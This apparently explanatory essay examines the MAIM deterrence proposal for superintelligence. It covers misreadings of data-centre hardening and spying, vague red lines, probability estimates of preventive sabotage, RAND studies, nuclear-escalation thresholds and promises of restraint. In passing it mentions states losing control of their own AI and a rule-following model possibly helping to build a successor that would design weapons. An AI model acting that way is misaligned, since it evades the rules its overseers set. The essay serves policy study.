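Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a country threatened with sabotage would have good reason to protect its data centres even if it planned no aggression. Suppose that, when threatened, 90 percent of countries seeking dominance would fortify their data centres, as would 70 percent of other countries. A government that had put the chance that a rival was seeking dominance at 20 percent should raise it only to about 24 percent after seeing the fortifications.

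### Spying that looks like theft or sabotage

States need good information to avoid attacking harmless projects, and under MAIM much of it would come from spies. Arnold warns that a state that discovers a spy may conclude that its rival is stealing its methods to win the race. The superpowers tolerated some spying during the Cold War, but botched missions still sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation.

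A government might also mistake spying for the first stage of an attack. An intruder who can read a laboratory's files may be able to damage them, and the laboratory cannot easily tell which the intruder intends. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a frightened government could blame a rival for an accident.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it as normal work for intelligence and cyber agencies. That is probably true, but it also gives the state being spied on reason to suspect that the spy is preparing sabotage. Their better answer is inspection, which could show that a project is harmless without revealing how its models work. Both sides would need to trust the inspectors' tools and be confident that the other had not secretly altered them.

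Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could still spy on them. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges states to protect powerful models from terrorists and other rogue actors, and a weakness left open for Chinese or American intelligence could let a criminal group in too.

### No agreed red line

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no comparable event to which a rival could threaten to respond. The United States might add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and China would never see a clear moment to intervene.

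Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line and add that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

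These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve acts the other side can choose to avoid. A government knows whether it has ordered an attack on a power grid, but a company that lets AI write more of its research code each month may not know when a foreign government will decide it has gone too far. If the company cannot tell what would keep it safe, it has less reason to hold back.

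Hendrycks and Khoja expect diplomats to make the limits clearer over time. If diplomacy fails, they say, a state could use a small act of sabotage to show its rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could leave time for negotiation. But the victim would understand the warning only if it noticed the sabotage, identified who was responsible and knew which activity had provoked it, and covert sabotage is designed to prevent at least the first two. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but it would still need to know which activity to stop.

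A threat of sabotage can also fail when both sides understand it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a threatened state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, and that the threat would make the state spend money on protection. They also think its rival could steer it towards less dangerous methods by threatening only the most dangerous ones.

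### Whether states would attack

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to operate in practice, using the case where the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He divides the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
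| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks of this kind would substantially slow AI development. Lowering each figure by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten would increase it to about 39 percent. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, but someone who accepts them would find every step of the argument more likely than not and still expect the argument as a whole to fail.

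*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), starts from the history of preventive war and analyses three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

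RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes this version in the newsletter *Import AI 430* and says that four considerations affect the risk of preventive attack.

- How large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, and whether it would leave them vulnerable to a hostile rival.
- How well an attack would work.
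- How much the attack would cost.
- Whether leaders think a later conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The risk of attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to build it. They might then accept the danger of attacking if they thought they could avoid a general war. Because these conditions are mostly beliefs, a government could attack because it wrongly believed that AGI would be decisive, or do nothing because it wrongly believed that AGI would change little. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another RAND study, found that exercise participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. That response would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, through which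 officials might have challenged a bad estimate.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This nearly reverses the usual account of MAIM, in which the trailing country sabotages the leader. A leader that already had AGI might expect to suffer less from attacking. It would then have to estimate how soon others would catch up, which is as hard as estimating how far ahead a leader is.

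The RAND analysis recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to reduce the danger, because an attack on them would be less likely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer states to avoid hardening that others might see as a drastic escalation. They disagree partly about which mistake to fear more. Vulnerable data centres make it easier to stop a dangerous project but more tempting to attack a harmless one.

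### An action threshold near zero

Suppose a government accepts that a rival's superintelligence could destroy it. As the threatened loss grows, the action threshold falls towards zero. The table uses the earlier example, in which an attack causes a loss of 10 and works half the time.

| Threatened loss | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1% |
| 200,000 | 0.01% |
| Infinite | 0% |

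With a threshold of 0.01 percent, a rumour would justify an attack, and no inspection could clear a large AI laboratory. As with the one percent doctrine, better intelligence would not change the decision. The rival could use the same calculation to justify attacking first. A government that feared losing control of AI would also have to shut down its own laboratories.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping the accepted risk of losing control of AI very low, near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton proposed before the first atomic test. Compton said that the chance of igniting the atmosphere should be no more than about three in a million. That may be a sensible limit for a country deciding whether to go ahead with its own experiment, since it can usually wait, but it cannot serve as the threshold for attacking someone else's experiment, because the attack could itself cause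 a catastrophe.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage could escalate. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile attack on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

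The formula for the action threshold can include this cost. Let r be the extra chance of nuclear war that the attack creates, and N the loss from such a war. As before, L is the loss from the rival's AI and q is the chance that the attack prevents it. If N and L are both enormous, the ordinary cost of the attack hardly matters, and the threshold is roughly

p* = (r × N) / (q × L)

If an attack again works half the time, the threshold depends on how likely nuclear war is and how bad it would be compared with the threatened loss.

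| Extra chance of nuclear war (r) | Harm of nuclear war compared with the threatened loss (N / L) | Action threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 2% |
| 5% | One tenth | 1% |
| 5% | Equal | 10% |
| 5% | Double | 20% |
| 20% | Equal | 40% |

Multiplying both losses by a million does not change the table. An enormous threatened loss brings the threshold close to zero only if it is far worse than nuclear war. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but thinks many people would survive a nuclear war, will accept a low threshold, while someone who mainly fears rule by a foreign power may think nuclear war the greater disaster and demand much stronger evidence.

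Supporters of MAIM can reply that r should include only the danger that sabotage adds. Hendrycks and Khoja think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would itself make war likely. If the chance of nuclear war were 4 percent without sabotage and 5 percent with it, r would be only 1 percent. Sabotage that prevented a later war could even reduce the total risk. This reply is sound if the race is as dangerous as they think, but it makes r the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

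They would also start with the mildest measures. Suppose covert interference adds a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war and works 10 percent of the time, while a missile strike adds 20 percent and works half the time. If nuclear war and the rival's AI would be equally harmful, the threshold is 5 percent for interference and 40 percent for the strike. A government could therefore have enough evidence to justify interference but far too little for a strike. The calculation assumes that the victim would respond mildly to mild sabotage, but Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended.

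An attack that merely delays a project prevents the loss only if someone uses the time well, for example by making the technology safer or negotiating an agreement. If the rival rebuilds in secret with less attention to safety, the attack may have increased the danger. Israel's raid on Osirak seems to have had a similar effect on Iraq's nuclear programme.

### Promising not to dominate

A leading state could also try to lower the probability its rivals assign to the threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper argues that convincing them would serve American interests, because a war with a major rival would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

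Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. AI could make the United States so powerful that penalties that restrain it today would no longer matter, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The country's leaders or their aims could also change, which they call the type shift problem. Even a sincere promise by one president would be weak evidence of what a successor would do with overwhelming power.

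States often show that they are sincere by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest find that spending money would not work here, because a state planning domination would spend just as much to avoid an attack until it was ready. A penalty for breaking a promise is better in principle, but it has to exceed the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive government valued domination at 1,000 and the damage to its reputation at only 50, the penalty would not stop it.

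They suggest that the United States combine several measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Developers cannot yet make a model follow such rules reliably, and a rival would have to verify both that the known models followed them and that no secret model existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still help build a successor that would design them.

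A more speculative idea is for the United States to house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would make the promise somewhat more credible, but a country about to dominate the world might consider the chips a small loss, even if they look valuable today. An aggressive United States might also be able to take them back.

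Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to use it against them, these measures would probably not reassure them fully. Real governments are less certain, so American restraint would not need to reassure them as much. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 40 percent chance that the United States would gain that power first if AI can provide it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. The overall chance is 12 percent. If American restraint halves the chance that the United States would use its power this way, the overall chance falls to 6 percent. If Chinese leaders would attack only when the overall chance exceeded 10 percent, that reduction would be enough to prevent an attack.

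Some signals could make matters worse. If Congress suddenly passed rules for AI weapons, rivals might infer that the United States was about to have them. Promises of restraint do not reduce the danger of the United States losing control of its own system, so a rival that feared an accident would want evidence that the system was safe.

### Whether there is a race to stop

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives this danger as much attention as the possibility of war. It argues that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, trigger a war, or lose control of the technology. A race would increase the risk of losing control by leaving less time for safety research and making it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

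They see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could plainly see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The evidence that would best justify sabotage would therefore also make a larger war more likely. A race could also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

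Rendall and colleagues also question the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. China has not obviously spoken or acted in public as if it were. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of this story. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have private information about AI and may gain from policies meant to beat China. Iraq's history before 1991 shows that public restraint is weak evidence about a secret programme. But a government that assumed China was racing, and interpreted every new data centre accordingly, would repeat the mistake American analysts made about Iraq in 2002.

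The belief could also be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce a race and try to win it, China may decide that it has to compete, and each country will see the other's response as proof of its original suspicion. Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperating on AI safety, which could help whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it. Other proposals also rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. A government could begin that work without knowing how close any rival was to superintelligence.
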